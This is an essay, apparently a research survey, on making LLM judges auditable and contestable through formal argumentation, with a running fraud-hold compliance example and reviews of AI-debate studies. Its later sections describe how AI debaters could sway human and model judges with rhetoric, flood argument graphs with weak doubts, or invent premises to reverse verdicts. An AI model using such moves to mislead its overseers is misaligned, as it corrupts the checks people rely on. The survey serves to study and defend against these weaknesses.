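Reducing this disagreement may be the wrong aim. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a language model choosing one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the people who would normally debate the choice. They reply to He and colleagues that disagreement between judges can show that reasonable people disagree. If every judge gave the same answer, a contested choice would look like a neutral application of the rule.

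This objection applies especially to formal rules. If a company defines "emergency" as a threat to someone's health, its system will consistently reject a caller who is about to lose their home. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that early interpretations can become defaults that are difficult to revisit later. They compare this with courts, which sometimes decide cases on narrow grounds or postpone a decision to keep a question open.

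A defender of formal rules can answer that somebody has to decide the case anyway. A written definition at least shows which meaning the company chose and lets people object to it, whereas an LLM judge may apply an equally narrow definition without stating it. I think this is a good answer when the policy's owner has approved the definition.

 It is weaker when a model wrote the definition and nobody reviewed it.

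### When a system can answer "undecided"

When a policy supports two meanings, a formal system doesn't have to choose one, because grounded semantics can leave the conflict undecided. However, the solver can report a conflict only if its input contains one. If a model answers that a call was an emergency, the solver receives that answer as a settled fact and can't report that the policy was ambiguous.

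To prevent this, a system could ask the model for a narrow and a broad reading of each open-textured term and compute the verdict under each. Suppose the fraud-hold policy also permits disclosure in an emergency, and a verified caller's problem counts as an emergency only under the broad reading. If a supervisor has approved lifting the hold, the assistant complied under both readings, and nobody needs to settle what "emergency" means. Without that approval, the verdicts differ, and the system can return "undecided" and identify "emergency" as the cause.

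LLM judges can also abstain, and Liao and colleagues let theirs answer "unsure". But explicit rules determine when a formal system abstains, whereas an LLM judge's threshold for being unsure may vary between runs.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system that detects ambiguity without formal rules. It judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, it sends the case to the policy's writers, who can then clarify the text.

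This approach works best if verdicts change mainly in ambiguous cases, but the results of Weng and colleagues suggest that they often don't. Many of the cases sent to people would be clear ones on which the judge was unstable. The system would also miss any case that the judge got wrong under every paraphrase, so reviewers would need to check a random sample of the cases on which all the verdicts agreed.

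## Can a verdict be audited and contested?

Reviewers who check a sample of verdicts need more than the word "compliant". They may want a record from which they can recompute the verdict, an explanation of why the system reached that verdict rather than the opposite one, or a way to change it. A system can offer one of these without the others. For example, publishing a company's program and inputs lets anyone recompute a verdict but doesn't give customers a way to correct a mistake.

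European law also separates explanation from challenge. The EU's data protection regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions, and it lets them ask for human intervention and challenge the result (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025, *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*).

### Three requests about one verdict

To recompute the verdict in the fraud-hold case, an auditor needs the version of the rules then in force, the four facts with the log entry behind each, and the semantics used. The auditor's own solver will then accept B (the customer was verified) and D (a supervisor approved) and reject A (the charge of a violation). If the system uses graded strengths, the record must also include the base scores and the threshold. With an LLM judge, even a complete record of the prompt may not be enough to reproduce the verdict, because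 a provider can change the model without changing its name.

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a standard format for such records. Each record lists a claim, the evidence for it, the tests it went through and the verdict. Systems add corrections without overwriting earlier entries, and must not store a memory or approve a plan without a record. Chang and Chang compare the format to the log a database uses to recover from a crash, which doesn't make the database more accurate. So far TRACE is a design without performance results.

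Recomputing a verdict can't reveal that the model misread a fact. If the approval was for another account, everyone who recomputes the verdict from the record will get the same wrong answer.

An explanation should identify the facts that made the difference. In Prajescu and Confalonieri's terms, a counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have led to another outcome, and a semi-factual explanation gives a fact that could have been different without affecting the outcome. A program can find both by changing one fact at a time.

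| Change to the fraud-hold case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| None | compliant |
| The assistant disclosed nothing | compliant |
| The customer failed the identity check | violation |
| There was no fraud hold | compliant |
| No supervisor approved | violation |

Either a failed identity check or a missing approval would reverse the verdict on its own. The fraud hold is semi-factual, meaning that the verdict would be the same without it. A good explanation would still mention the hold, because it is the only reason the assistant needed an approval.

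When arguments have graded strengths, the smallest change that reverses the verdict is a change to a base score. Under DF-QuAD with every base score at 0.8, lowering B's score to about 0.45 or D's to about 0.34 changes the verdict to a violation. No change to the score of A or C alone is enough. The smallest change therefore concerns the identity check, even if the approval is the fact in doubt. An auditor should look for the most plausible mistake, which may not be the smallest.

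To contest the verdict, the customer's lawyer can add an argument, E, that the approval was for another account. E attacks D, so the fraud hold (C) counts again and defeats B. The grounded extension becomes {A, C, E}, and the verdict changes to "violation". Under DF-QuAD, if E also has a base score of 0.8, A's strength rises from 0.262 to 0.590.

### What the contestability proofs guarantee

Freedman and colleagues define two properties that make the effect of such a challenge predictable. An argument is "pro" if the path from it to the main claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. With A as the main claim, C and E are pro, and B and D are con.

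- Base score contestability: raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the strength of the main claim, and raising that of a con argument never increases it.
- Argument relation contestability: adding a pro argument never lowers the strength of the main claim, and adding a con argument never increases it.

DF-QuAD provably has both properties when the graph is a tree. An LLM judge has no such guarantee, since a customer who adds a minor point to an appeal might distract the judge from a better one.

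However, an edit that "never lowers" a strength may also leave it unchanged. If D has a base score of 1 and no attackers, raising C's base score leaves C's strength at 0. Quadratic energy semantics satisfies stricter versions of the properties, in which such edits do change the main claim's strength, but the verdict may still stay the same, as it does in the running example when D's base score rises to 1.

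Someone also has to score the challenge, and under DF-QuAD, E reverses the verdict only if its base score is at least about 0.58. If the model that scored the original arguments also scores E, the customer's appeal depends on that same model's judgment. If customers choose the scores, they can often get the verdict they want. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a user corrects the verdict by lowering an opposing argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5 because its reasoning is fallacious, but the properties would hold equally well if the user had been wrong.

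### Working backwards from a desired strength

Yin and colleagues start from the result. A user names the strength that an argument should have, and an algorithm searches for changes that produce it. It leaves the base scores alone and gives each attack or support a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies the strength of the argument it comes from. A base score represents how credible an argument is, and a weight represents how relevant it is to the argument it attacks or supports. If w is the weight of B's attack on A, DF-QuAD gives

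σ(A) = 0.8 × (1 − w × σ(B))

The algorithm can give A any strength from 0.16 to 0.8 by changing the weights in the running example. Yin and colleagues prove that, under the usual semantics, an argument in a graph without cycles can reach every strength between its minimum and maximum. The algorithm measures how much a tiny change in each weight changes A's strength, adjusts all the weights in proportion, and repeats until A reaches the chosen value. With every weight starting at 1, the first measurements are as follows.

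| Attack | Effect on A per unit of weight |
|---|---|
| B on A | −0.538 |
| C on B | +0.102 |
| D on C | −0.410 |

To raise A to 0.5, the algorithm would therefore reduce the weights of B's and D's attacks. In tests on random graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, it always reached the desired strength and took less than 1.5 seconds on average. The tests involved no real disputes or users.

In Yin and colleagues' film recommendation example, a user wants a film's score to be 0.3 instead of 0.827, which is reasonable because the user is the authority on their own taste. In the fraud-hold case, reducing B's weight would treat verifying a customer as only a partial excuse for a disclosure, which is not the policy. Starting from the desired verdict is a poor way to correct a compliance decision, but an auditor can still use the measurements to see which links affect the result most.

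### One correction for many cases

A correction to an ArgLLM graph affects only the case at hand, so the system can make the same mistake the next day. In 2026, Dejl, Williams and Toni, in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, introduced ArgEval, which builds argument graphs once and reuses them. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the policy documents and lists the possible decisions.
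2. For each decision, the model writes arguments for and against it, gives each a base score, and states when it applies in a form that a program can check, such as "age 65 or over".
3. For each new case, the model extracts the relevant facts. A program removes the arguments that don't apply and computes the strength of each decision with DF-QuAD.

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They used four clinical guidelines as the policy documents and kept nine treatments from them. They created 360 short patient descriptions by combining ages, tumour locations and other details, and labelled each treatment for each patient as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended. The labels came from rules that an oncologist had helped to write and had reviewed.

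The table shows how often the systems' scores matched these labels. The baselines were a model that scored each treatment directly and a version of ArgLLM that wrote new arguments for every patient. The ranges cover different settings of each method.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 87.8% | 86.3% | 5.4–6.6 |
| ArgLLM | 84.3–86.8% | 82.2–86.2% | 19.9–25.8 |
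| ArgEval | 44.3–84.9% | 62.8–88.2% | 0.6–2.3 |

ArgEval was by far the cheapest method, and one version had the highest match rate. But its results depended heavily on the settings, because a flaw in a shared graph affects every patient. The match rate is also a lenient measure. Scores from 0.5 to 1 matched "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matched "maybe", and 0 to 0.5 matched "not recommended", so a system that always answered 0.5 would match every label. Dejl and colleagues also measured how well the systems ranked the treatments. The best version of ArgEval scored about 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.96 for direct scoring.

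They then corrected the results for one patient, an 85-year-old with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. ArgEval had ranked surgery and a long course of radiotherapy too high. They adjusted the scores of six arguments about the radiotherapy and clarified in the definitions of two facts that a tumour in the thalamus rules out safe surgery. After these changes, the match rate over all 360 patients rose from 80.1% to 87.8%.

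This shows that one correction can improve many decisions, but the conditions were favourable. Dejl and colleagues made the corrections themselves and deliberately chose a version of ArgEval with moderate results, and a third of the patients had a tumour in the thalamus. The clarification about surgery is also a better correction than the change to the radiotherapy scores. It states a medical reason that a doctor can check, whereas Dejl and colleagues changed the scores just enough to bring the treatment below 0.5 for this patient.

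A bad correction to a shared graph also affects later cases. Suppose a customer proves that a supervisor's approval was forged. If the company responds by lowering the base score of all approvals, it may find violations in later cases where the approval was genuine. It should correct the fact in this case and change the shared rules only if they were wrong.

### Checking a risk assessment against facts

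Cakar and Kristensson (2026) argue in *The Argument is the Explanation* that people should judge AI systems as they judge each other. People cannot observe the neural processes behind a colleague's advice, but they can check the colleague's arguments.

The system assesses risks with the Structured What-If Technique, in which a panel of experts asks what could go wrong and what would follow. Language models play the experts and write a joint report. Another model divides the report into claims, and a small classifier decides whether one claim supports another, attacks it or does neither. These relations form a graph in bipolar assumption-based argumentation, which represents both support and attack. Users can add a list of known facts, and the program flags any claim that a fact attacks. It can then send these claims back to the models for revision.

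In a demonstration, Cakar and Kristensson picked claims from a report and wrote facts that contradicted them, and the system found the contradictions. The demonstration doesn't measure how many contradictions the system would miss in normal use. In a separate test on short texts, the classifier missed about 30% of attacks. If it misses a fact's attack on a false claim, that claim looks as sound as any other.

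Their solver also looks for the largest sets of arguments that can be accepted together. This may suit a report whose parts build on each other, but it is risky for deciding compliance. When the records of the supervisor's decision conflict, a system that chose the larger preferred extension would find a violation merely because the side alleging one has three arguments and the other has two.

### Scores without reasons

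Critics can object that an argument graph shows how the scores became a verdict, but not why the model gave those scores or left an argument out. Freedman and colleagues call their graphs faithful explanations because the arguments and scores determine the verdict. The graphs are faithful to the calculation, but the scores come from a language model as opaque as any other LLM judge.

The scores can also combine several judgments. Freedman and colleagues used a prompt requesting one number that reflects both whether an argument is true and how well it supports or attacks its target. If the supervisor's approval gets a score of 0.3, a reader can't tell whether the score reflects doubt about the log entry or doubt that an approval lifts a fraud hold. The claim's own starting score is given without any argument, and it largely determined the result in the example about Kepler's works.

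Omissions are worse because the graph doesn't show why an argument is missing. The same system tells the model to write an argument only if it can find a convincing one, so a missing argument may mean either that no good argument exists or that the model failed to think of it. If the model overlooks the approval in the fraud-hold case, the graph will contain a complete and faithful explanation of the wrong verdict.

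Defenders can reply that people can at least see the disputed steps and test them separately. An auditor can compare the approval's score with the log entry, ask other models to score the approval, or check whether similar entries got similar scores. In ArgEval, an auditor could search the conditions for any that mention the patient's sex, which should not affect the treatment. An LLM judge that returns only a verdict and some prose makes it much harder to tell which step to test.

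This reply is convincing for scores but only partly for omissions. It works best when the policy's owner has approved a set of rules, because the rules supply a list of questions, which a system that invents its arguments for each case doesn't have. If one rule is that an approval lifts a fraud hold, the program can require an answer to "Was there an approval?" in every case with a hold. The model may still answer wrongly, but it can't skip the question unnoticed.

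### Can people find the errors?

Making a step visible helps only if somebody notices when it is wrong. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 students to check solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats. Each solution had four to seven steps, and nine of the ten solutions were wrong.

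| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

A student who called every solution wrong would have judged 90% of them correctly, so the last column is more informative. The graph also did best in that column. But all three interactive formats beat plain text and did not differ significantly from one another in overall accuracy, so much of the benefit may come from features such as coloured highlights and step-by-step controls.

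*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma et al., 2026) compared text with argument graphs with the same content in a study of 204 people. On hard verbal logic puzzles, people with the graph followed the AI's wrong reasoning 20 percentage points less often and corrected its errors 18 points more often. The graph made no clear difference on easy verbal puzzles. On visual puzzles, it reduced error correction by 23 points, perhaps because people had to translate between the picture and the written claims.

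People preferred the format they did worse with. They found graphs for verbal puzzles more demanding and less satisfying than text, but rated graphs for visual puzzles as more helpful. A company that chose its audit tool by asking reviewers which one they liked could therefore pick the wrong one.

Policy disputes are mostly verbal, so these results are encouraging for small graphs, but less so for large ones. When Wang and colleagues showed early designs to ten people, some found the number of nodes overwhelming, and one suggested three or four layers with three to five nodes each. The fraud-hold case fits easily within that limit, but one sample reply from Cakar and Kristensson's risk assessment system refers to claims numbered as high as 512.

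*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for working with arguments from many documents. A language model can propose changes to a graph, but they take effect only when a person accepts them. The arguments originally extracted from the documents stay unchanged, so a reviewer can reject a mistake without erasing the evidence of it. The four professionals who tried the tool, including one from law, wanted to know how authoritative and recent a piece of evidence was, as well as its role in the argument. The study didn't measure how many errors they found.

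None of these studies tested whether people can find errors in a graph with hundreds of arguments, or notice that a policy exception is missing. For large graphs, a program could first show reviewers the arguments whose removal would reverse the verdict and let them open the rest as needed. But arguments missing from the graph wouldn't appear in that list, so reviewers would still need to read the policy and the log.

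## Persuasive but invalid moves

A debater who wants to win may put mistakes in an argument graph on purpose, in addition to any honest ones. Some invalid moves stop working when a program computes the verdict from approved rules, but others remain just as effective.

### Six kinds of invalid move

The table sorts these moves by what a formal structure can do about them, with examples from the fraud-hold case.

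| Move | Example | What a formal structure can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance | The customer was very distressed. | Reject it, because no rule mentions distress | Decide whether distress counts towards an open-textured term such as "emergency" |
| Repetition | The defence says in three different ways that the customer was verified. | Count the argument once | Recognise a paraphrase without a model's help |
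| Jargon | "Tier-two authentication protocols were fully satisfied." | Reduce it to the fact "verified" | Stop the wording from impressing the model that extracts the fact |
| Fallacious inference | Nobody complained, so the disclosure was allowed. | Reject a step that no rule supports | Judge whether a debater has used a legitimate kind of inference properly |
| False premise | The accuser invents a log entry that cancels the approval. | Require a source | Tell whether the source is genuine |
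| Selective omission | The accuser mentions the hold but not the approval. | Ask about an approval whenever there is a hold | Notice a fact that no rule mentions |

Formal rules protect best against irrelevant arguments, and only when the policy is specific. If the policy allowed disclosure "where reasonable", the customer's distress might be relevant, and a program could no longer reject it automatically. False premises are the hardest to stop because a solver treats an invented log entry exactly like a real one. Obfuscated arguments are a separate problem because neither debater can find the flaw in them.

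### Rhetoric and human judges

An experiment with detective stories gives some idea of how much rhetoric can affect a debate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had one language model accuse the real culprit and another accuse an innocent suspect. Each had three turns, and neither was allowed to invent facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four techniques:

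- anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to rely on what they hear first
- verbosity
- professional-sounding jargon
- fallacies, such as straw men and false dilemmas

The experiment used four stories, each with one plain debate and 16 altered ones, for a total of 68 debates. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the real culprit. On average, the techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side was therefore about 17 percentage points more likely to win when it used a technique than when its opponent did.

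The estimated effects were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant alone, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that rhetoric had an effect, but not which technique designers of debate protocols should worry about most. Part of the verbosity effect may have been legitimate, because the longer versions included an extra supporting reason.

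Liu and colleagues also screened the altered debates, keeping only those where at least one of six language model judges moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Unscreened debates would probably have had a smaller effect. But training a debater to win would select for successful rhetoric in a similar way, so the screened debates may be a better guide to what a trained debater would do.

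The set-up also left out debate's main defence against manipulation, the opponent's chance to respond. Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments but kept the opponent's turns from the plain debate, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or ask what the jargon meant. The effect might have been smaller if it could.

Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side. They chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Among participants who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Better detectives may pay more attention to evidence, so this does not prove that directing judges to it would help. The result modestly supports argument graphs, which link each claim to its evidence.

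Participants were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order doesn't affect a solver, but it may affect the model that extracts the arguments.

### Advocacy and model judges

Language models are also sensitive to who argues a case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of each case. Then 20 judges, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, decided between arguments by two of the four models.

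Each advocate argued for a randomly chosen side, so if one won much more than half the time, the reason was its arguments and not the merits of its cases. Suttle and Lillis measured a judge's persuadability by a given pair of advocates as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases that the two advocates won, and n is the number of trials. The result is 0 if they won equally often and 0.5 if one always won. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, which means that the more successful advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time.

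The table shows results for five of the judges. The first column of figures uses the pair of advocates whose success differed most. The last column shows how often a judge abandoned its initial decision after reading only an argument for the other side.

| Judge | Win rate of the more successful advocate | Verdicts that changed when the speaking order was reversed | Decisions that changed after a one-sided argument |
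|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano changed most of its verdicts when the speaking order changed, so it seems it could not tell which argument was stronger. It also looks the hardest to persuade in the first column, so a company that chose a judge because advocates had little effect on it could end up with one that was close to guessing.

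A judge should be somewhat persuadable, because better legal arguments should affect the ruling. Suttle and Lillis tested whether legal content mattered by having a model argue against a copy of itself that had not seen the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, so content had some effect, but its win rate was only 51% to 68%.

The judges also seem to have responded to something that people with legal training did not value. They consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates are a rough standard at best, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs.

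As judges, all four versions of Qwen3 favoured the advocate who made more arguments, by up to 59% to 41%, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. A debater trained to win with one of these judges could therefore learn habits that hurt its chances with another.

The cases were chosen because experts disagreed about them. Advocacy would probably have less effect in a clear case like the fraud-hold example, but the experiment did not test that.

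Persuasiveness and quality can diverge even when models rate the arguments. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) found that in debates on moral and other subjective questions, models won more often when they defended positions they already held. But when another model compared the arguments in pairs, it gave higher ratings to arguments that went against the debaters' own positions.

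### Argument schemes and critical questions

In a compliance debate, the debaters have to argue about evidence as well as the rules in the policy. Arguing about evidence involves everyday inferences from testimony, expert opinion and other signs. Douglas Walton's catalogue contains more than sixty patterns of such inference, known as argument schemes. Each scheme comes with critical questions that must have satisfactory answers for an argument of that pattern to hold.

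The scheme for expert opinion looks like this:

E is an expert in field F.

E asserts that p is true.

p belongs to field F.

Therefore, presumably, p is true.

The critical questions for an argument from expert opinion include whether the person is an expert, whether the claim is within their field, and whether it rests on evidence. Suppose the accuser in the fraud-hold case quotes the engineer who maintains the company's log. The table compares two things the engineer might have said.

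| Critical question | "The 14:02 approval is a test entry." | "A supervisor can't lift a fraud hold." |
|---|---|---|
| Is the engineer a genuine expert? | Yes, on the log | Yes, on the log |
| Is the claim within that field? | Yes | No, it is about the policy |
| Does the claim rest on evidence? | Yes, the entry's database record | No, only a general impression |

The first statement is a good reason to reject the approval, and rejecting it would change the verdict to a violation. The second has the same form and comes from the same person, but it should have no effect. On Walton's account, a fallacy is typically an argument like the second, which follows a legitimate scheme but fails one of its critical questions. This also explains why fallacies are persuasive, since they look like good arguments of the same kind. The account fits some fallacies, such as false dilemmas, less neatly.

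ASPIC+ can represent a scheme as a defeasible rule and a failed critical question as an attack. Showing that the claim is outside the engineer's field undermines a premise. Evidence that the accuser paid the engineer undercuts the inference, and a second expert who disagrees rebuts the conclusion. A program can therefore list attacks for the opponent to consider whenever someone uses the scheme.

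The protocol also has to specify who must answer a critical question. If asking one were enough to suspend an argument, a debater could stall by questioning every argument. If the questioner always had to bring evidence, a debater might get away with citing an invented expert. Carneades allows a compromise in which the accuser has to show that the engineer is an expert, and the defence has to show that the engineer is biased.

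### Recognising a pattern and judging its use

A simpler idea is to have a model detect fallacies and discount them. Models do well on existing tests of this skill, but *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) shows that those tests rarely include the difficult cases, which are valid arguments that use the same scheme as a fallacy, such as a proper appeal to an expert. Annotators found only three such arguments among 183 sampled items that four benchmarks classed as not fallacious.

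Singh and colleagues therefore generated hundreds of these arguments on the same topics as existing fallacies. Three annotators checked a sample of 72 and confirmed that 67 were valid. The table shows how often four detectors wrongly flagged a valid argument. One of them, ModernBERT, is a small language model that they had trained on one of the benchmarks. The other three had no special training.

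| Detector | Benchmark's own valid items | New valid arguments with a fallacy's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

For comparison, Singh and colleagues wrote arguments on the same topics but with a different scheme from the original fallacy's. ModernBERT labelled 85.9% of these with the fallacy that matched their new scheme and 0.4% with the original fallacy. It had learned to recognise schemes but not to tell whether an argument used them correctly.

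The results for the three larger models depended on the prompt. When Singh and colleagues asked only whether an argument was fallacious, not which fallacy it contained, these models flagged the new arguments less often than the benchmark's own valid items. Having to choose from a list of fallacies may encourage a model to find one.

A fallacy detector like ModernBERT could penalise an honest accuser for citing the log engineer correctly. The defence could exploit this by calling every reference to an expert an appeal to authority. Asking the judge a specific critical question, such as whether the engineer's claim is about the log, seems better than asking whether the argument is a fallacy.

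### Generating the questions

Language models can write critical questions too, with mixed success. In a 2025 competition, systems from 13 teams read passages from real debates and wrote three critical questions about each. A question counted as useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea et al., 2025) reports that 67.6% of the winning system's questions were useful, compared with 44.1% and 52.9% for two baseline models. Three of the four best teams gave their systems information about argument schemes, which tended to make the questions more useful but also more alike.

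The winning team wrote half of its candidate questions with the schemes and half without. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with smaller models which suggests that choosing among questions was harder than writing them. One model wrote eight questions per passage and another chose three. Of the chosen questions, 59.3% were useful, compared with 55.9% for a random choice. A perfect choice from the same candidates would have reached 93.5%.

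For common schemes, a debate protocol could avoid this problem by using Walton's standard questions instead of asking a model to choose the questions. That would take more time, and the judge would still have to recognise a bad answer.

*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a role closer to a judge's. The models played US Supreme Court justices and questioned an advocate whose last answer contained a deliberate flaw. The best models challenged seven of the ten types of flaw more than 80% of the time, but every model struggled with misleading numbers and unrepresentative samples.

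The models did much worse when the advocate conceded the case and began arguing for the other side. They challenged this reversal less than 10% of the time. A program that recorded each side's commitments could easily detect it. The models in this study, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions.

### Checking arguments before the judge reads them

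Another option is to remove invalid moves before they reach the judge. *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion* (Zhang and Ashley, 2025) tests this on three-ply arguments about trade secrets. In its reflective multi-agent method, a model drafts each ply and a "Factor Analyst" compares the draft with the factors in the cases. The analyst reports any invented factors and stops the argument if the precedent can't support it. An "Argument Polisher" then suggests ways to make the draft clearer and more persuasive. The first model may revise the draft once, and both agents then review it again.

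Zhang and Ashley tested the method with 90 sets of cases in each of three situations. In the first, a good argument was possible. In the other two, the system should have declined to argue, in one because the precedent had been decided against the side that wanted to cite it, and in the other because the cases shared no factors. The table shows how often the systems declined.

| Model | Precedent favoured the other side: one model → reflective method | No shared factors: one model → reflective method |
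|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% → 73% | 0% → 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% → 92% | 0% → 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% → 88% | 6% → 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% → 92% | 0% → 42% |

The reflective method also reduced omissions. When a good argument was possible, GPT-4o-mini used 77% of the available factors by itself and 89% with the method. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 87% to 90%.

These are large gains over a single model, but three of the four systems still argued from irrelevant precedents most of the time when the cases shared no factors. A program could have stopped all these arguments by comparing two lists of factors, and could also have checked who won the precedent. The results also depend heavily on the set-up. In the earlier test of three-ply arguments by Zhang, Gray and colleagues, GPT-4o declined 87% of the time without any reviewing agents.

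A reviewing model is more useful when the facts are in prose rather than in lists that a program can compare. But a compliance debate would be safer without the Argument Polisher, which is partly meant to make arguments more persuasive.

### Flooding the graph

A formal layer also gives debaters new ways to cheat. Suppose the accuser can't disprove the supervisor's approval but can raise many weak doubts about it. The supervisor might have been tired, the clock might have been wrong, or the entry might have been for another customer. The model that scores the arguments gives each doubt a strength of 0.2. Under DF-QuAD, in which every additional attacker weakens its target further, ten of these doubts reduce the approval's strength from 0.8 to

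0.8 × (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.086

The fraud hold then regains most of its strength, and the verdict changes to a violation. The table shows that four doubts are enough.

| Doubts about the approval, each at 0.2 | Strength of the approval (D) | Strength of the charge (A) | Verdict at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.262 | compliant |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.344 | compliant |
| 3 | 0.410 | 0.462 | compliant |
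| 4 | 0.328 | 0.504 | violation |
| 10 | 0.086 | 0.628 | violation |

The calculation is correct if the ten doubts are independent and each has a 20% chance of being sound, because there is then an 89% chance that at least one is sound. It is wrong if the accuser has stated one doubt in ten ways. The chance that the doubt is sound is then still 20%, and the approval should keep a strength of 0.64.

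Scores that are slightly too high cause the same problem. If the model gives baseless objections 0.05 instead of 0, 17 of them are enough to reverse the verdict. Quadratic energy semantics is also vulnerable, since ten attackers at 0.2 reduce an argument from 0.8 to 0.16.

Some systems limit flooding by fixing the number of arguments. Qnt-Arg, by Han and colleagues, uses DF-QuAD or a version of it and takes one main argument from each speaker. At the next level, each speaker's agent adds one supporting and one attacking argument. A speaker can't gain by making more points, but a side with more speakers could still add more arguments to the graph.

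### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to merge duplicates. In the example, the system would have to reduce the ten versions to three or fewer to keep the correct verdict, but a debater could vary the wording until the system no longer detected the repetition. More aggressive merging might combine objections that are different. "The approval was for another customer" and "the approval was for another account" sound alike, but a customer can have two accounts, so the log might refute only one of the objections.

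Another remedy is to count only the strongest attacker. *Inferring Attack Relations for Gradual Semantics* (2022) describes weighted max-based semantics, which does this. It divides an argument's base score by one plus the strength of its strongest attacker, so the approval would fall to 0.667 whether it faced one doubt at 0.2 or ten. However, even the strongest possible attacker can only halve a base score. In the running example, the charge would end at 0.515 even if nobody questioned the approval, and the assistant would lose. Using DF-QuAD's formula with only the strongest attacker would avoid this error and leave the charge at 0.344 after any number of doubts at 0.2.

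Both versions would treat ten independent pieces of weak evidence as no better than one, which could let a real violation go unpunished. *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (2018) discusses two conflicting principles for ranking arguments. Under cardinality precedence, the argument with fewer attackers ranks higher, while under quality precedence, the one whose strongest attacker is weaker does. The principles require opposite rankings when one argument has a single strong attacker and another has two weak ones, so no semantics can always satisfy both.

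Under grounded semantics, ten copies of an attack have no more effect than one. But a single weak objection can defeat the argument for approval if nobody answers it.

Priorities can prevent some of this. If the policy ranks a supervisor's console above speculation, speculative attacks on the approval record fail in ASPIC+. But undercutting attacks succeed whatever their rank, so the protocol would also have to restrict undercutters to approved rules and schemes. Debaters could not then use a valid undercutter that nobody had foreseen.

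Limits on moves have similar drawbacks. A protocol that applied Prakken's strictest relevance rule and judged the winner by DF-QuAD strength would reject each weak doubt, because none changes the verdict alone. It would also reject an honest accuser's four independent pieces of circumstantial evidence, unless the accuser could present them as one argument. A cap of three objections per argument would work if each objection had a strength of 0.2, but at 0.26 three would be enough to reverse the verdict.

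A policy with approved rules leaves less room for flooding, because the program only checks whether a supervisor approved. But a model still has to determine whether the supervisor did, and the accuser can present all ten doubts to that model instead.

### Debaters trained to exploit the rules

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests a formal layer against debaters trained to exploit it. The debaters in Liu and colleagues' detective stories followed instructions to use particular techniques. The adversaries in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) also followed prompts, in their case to defend a wrong answer confidently. They had the same output limit as the honest debaters, so they could not gain influence by writing more. *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (2026), a study of how models respond to personal attacks, recommends that future systems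 add formal dialogue rules to guide the models' behaviour.

Trained debaters might find weaknesses in a formal layer. The small model that Deveci and colleagues trained on ASPIC+ problems improved most at changing rules or premises to get a required result. Those changes were legitimate solutions to puzzles, but in a debate the same skill could help a model find an invented premise that would reverse the verdict.

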